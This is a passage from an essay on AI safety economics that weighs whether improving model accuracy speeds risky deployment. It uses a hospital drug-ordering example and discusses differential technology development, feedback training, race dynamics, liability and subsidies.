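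Companies that are behind may respond differently from leaders. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) varied the maximum risk to the players themselves across three versions of a race. Unsafe choices tracked the state of the competition rather than the level of risk or the players' own attitudes to risk. A stylised game is weak evidence about a software company that has legal and reputational concerns. In theoretical work, Stafford and colleagues find a related pattern only under some conditions. When rival states are highly adversarial and the lagging state is fairly close to the leader, the lagging state is willing to cut corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When the rivals are only moderately adversarial, the lagging state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

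### Changing the order

In the hospital example, the loss comes from the order of the improvements. If h falls from 4 to 2 first, the hospital still expects costs of 6.5 and waits. When v then falls to 2, society gains 1 a year from the first day. If v falls first, society loses 1 a year until h falls too, so a three-year gap produces a total loss of 3.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the general idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because a ban would have to hold everywhere. But they can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and potentially in what order. Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For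 example, vaccines should come before biological weapons. He considered technologies that help attack and defence equally to be neutral.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). They point to climate policy, where governments have promoted low-emission technologies ahead of others. Funders can favour defences such as vaccines, as well as technologies that make a risky technology safer or replace it. This works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues judge that both are sometimes possible, and that the principle can help even after a harmful technology has begun to spread. Their peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), uses a new name for much the same approach.

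A funder who sorted projects into "risk-reducing" and "risk-increasing" could defend putting factual reliability in either group. It makes existing uses safer, so it looks like a safety technology, but it also brings in new uses whose other dangers nobody has dealt with.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) note that some safety research also makes models more capable in general, a side effect they call a capabilities externality. They divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Because improving accuracy clearly advances general capability, they advise researchers who want an unmistakable gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty. They also ask researchers to measure how a new method affects both safety and general capability. For example, a team working on anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs, would report how much the method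 improves both detection and ordinary image recognition. If both improve, the method may not have made the system any safer than ordinary progress would have.

By this standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro's progress was a clearer gain for safety than Claude Fable 5.2's, because it came from guessing less, while Claude Fable 5.2's came mainly from knowing more. The distinction matters less to a hospital, because abstention lowers v just as knowledge does and so can lead the hospital to adopt the same uses. Abstention also reduces B a little, since the assistant leaves some questions unanswered, which may keep the hospital from adopting the least valuable uses.

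Hendrycks and Mazeika also considered the objection that safety work creates a false impression of safety and so leads to earlier deployment. In 2022 they thought the more obvious problem was that many companies had no credible safety effort, but they warned the field to guard against false security later. That warning is more relevant now that developers advertise their models' accuracy in medicine and law.

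### The precedent of human feedback

Training from human feedback is the best-known case of safety research that may have hastened deployment. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers worried about long-term safety did much of the early work because they wanted to teach models what people want in tasks that nobody can write exact rules for.

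Training with human feedback also made chatbots more pleasant and useful, and critics say it sped up their commercial release. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been available to software developers since 2020, but it was ChatGPT, trained with this method and released in late 2022, that set off a race among large companies. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that the method may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, models. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that training on users' preferences over tasks can amount to making models generally more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models.

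Defenders of the research doubt that it made so much difference. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, and its chat format let the public see abilities that models already had. Developers could have got much of the same behaviour by training on examples of good answers. Since companies wanted useful products, somebody would have developed the method before long.

If other people would have done the work six months later, the early researchers deserve less credit as well as less blame, because they brought forward both the safety benefits and the commercial race by only six months. Nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone without the method, so the size of either effect remains a guess.

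A better defence of feedback training is that researchers learned from it. They need a model that roughly does what people want before they can study subtler failures, such as wrong answers that look right to the person rating them. Without feedback training, people would also have taken longer to realise what models could do, and might have rushed harder when they found out. Defenders still hold that an improvement to feedback training is good for safety only if it addresses a failure that matters.

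Like training on human feedback, improving accuracy makes a model easier to sell because it removes a fault that customers notice. The argument that researchers learn from the improved models applies less well to accuracy. Models trained on feedback gave researchers realistic examples of the failures they wanted to study, but a model that states fewer falsehoods is no easier to test for whether it obeys planted instructions. Anything researchers learned about that failure would have to come from the wider use that accuracy makes possible.

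### What it would cost to hold accuracy back

In the example with 100 uses, suppose a regulator could keep v at 6 when it would otherwise fall to 2. This would prevent 40 new uses, which together would have caused society a loss of 40. But it would also deny an improvement worth 4 to each of the 30 uses already under way, a loss of 120, which is three times the harm prevented.

AI already has many uses in medicine. When a hospital's summary tool makes fewer mistakes, patients benefit immediately, whether or not the tool could resist an attack that may never come. MAI-DxO outperformed physicians in simulated cases, which suggests that people also die from errors that better software could have prevented.

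*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents an extreme version of the argument that delay causes harm. It compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because everyone now alive will die of something if nothing changes. Suppose someone has 40 years left but could have 400 if the technology succeeded. If only expected years of life mattered, that person should accept any risk of immediate death below 90%. Bostrom's own models also account for progress in safety, quality of life and a preference for years that come sooner, but they often support accepting a high risk too.

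Those models consider only the interests of people who already exist. In an introductory note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors, and that the paper leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk. For many parameter settings, the models' best strategy is to move quickly at first and then pause briefly before full deployment. This fits Bostrom's 2002 essay, which proposed changing the order in which technologies are developed and also argued for getting superintelligence early to help with other dangers.

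The surgery comparison supports different timing for different steps in a hospital. A patient with a failing heart may not be able to wait for a better diagnosis, so there is little reason to delay improvements in accuracy for assisted use. Most patients could wait a few months while a company tests whether strangers can trick its prescribing software. A short pause before autonomous use would do them little harm, though it would do more where no doctor is available to renew a prescription.

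### What people learn from use

Some faults, like those of Epic's sepsis tool, appear only when somebody tries a product on real patients, so waiting alone would not reveal them. Acemoglu and Lensman model a society that learns about a technology's risks as time passes. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology gradually, typically speeding up over time. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption, because more is at stake while the risks are still uncertain.

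Gans (2024), who also studies how fast to adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, describes this as a precautionary motive for delay. The motive is stronger if researchers can discover the faults in a laboratory than if the faults appear only in use, because in the second case a hospital learns nothing by waiting.

Suppose a year of using the drug-ordering assistant reveals how attackers plant instructions, and the developer's fix cuts h from 4 to 2. Society loses 1 in the first year and gains 1 in each later year, so it breaks even after two years. If nobody notices the attacks, it loses 1 every year. Learning from use therefore depends on records and on people who investigate failures. Factual errors tend to be easier to learn from than planted instructions, because a wrong dose is visible in the chart.

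### Why the market favours accuracy

The same k that makes some deployments harmful also affects which faults developers fix first. A hospital would pay up to 1 for an improvement that cuts v by 1, but only 0.25 for one that cuts h by 1. In this example, developers earn four times as much from reducing factual errors as from an equally valuable reduction in other failures.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of the market. In its model, companies that build products on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so the developer can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among these companies generally leads to more investment in safety. The result assumes that the companies are similar and that they bear the costs of safety failures. The second assumption fits factual errors well and some security failures, but not harm that stays with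 a patient who never finds out what went wrong.

Trying to slow progress on accuracy would therefore be futile as well as harmful. If a few safety researchers stopped working on it, the large developers would hardly slow down, because their customers pay for it. Bostrom argued in 2002 that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Those researchers could make more difference by working on failures that customers don't pay to remove, for instance by finding out whether hospital staff can reverse an agent's actions in time.

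### Making other failures rarer or more expensive

Reducing h and raising k are alternatives to slowing improvements in accuracy. The table shows the yearly result for society for both versions of the drug-ordering assistant, with B = 5 throughout and k = 0.25 unless stated otherwise.

| Policy | Result if h starts at 4 | Result if h starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Let v fall to 2 and do nothing else | −1 | +1 |
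| Keep v at 6 | 0 (not deployed) | 0 (not deployed) |
| Let v fall to 2 and raise k to 0.8 | 0 (not deployed) | +1 |
| Let v fall to 2 and halve h | +1 | +2 |

Holding accuracy back blocks both the good assistant and the bad one, while raising k blocks only the bad one. Raising k also lets developers earn more by reducing h, since a hospital would pay 0.8 instead of 0.25 to reduce h by 1. Halving h does best in both cases, but the table leaves out the cost of the research, and the result holds only if the research succeeds.

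Liability rules can raise k, but uncertainty about them can also discourage useful products. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. If companies expect to pay for more than the harm they cause, k is in effect above 1. The assistant with h = 2 would stay switched off if k rose above 1.5. Judging by the race experiment, higher penalties may also do little to restrain a company desperate to catch up.

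Governments can also make safety cheaper for developers, but subsidies can reduce safety if they make performance cheaper too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that cheaper computing power can improve or worsen safety, depending on whether safety or performance benefits more from extra computing. Under many conditions it is better to subsidise the less safety-conscious developer, because the more careful one will not give up as much safety to keep up. This applies to developers that want performance and value safety only because a disaster would wipe out their returns, so it may not hold for one that values safety for its own sake.

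Regulators who can't measure h or k can still limit what a company may use its AI to do. Utah limits Nolla to a short list of acne treatments. A more accurate model will make fewer mistakes with those treatments, but Nolla still can't use it to prescribe blood thinners.
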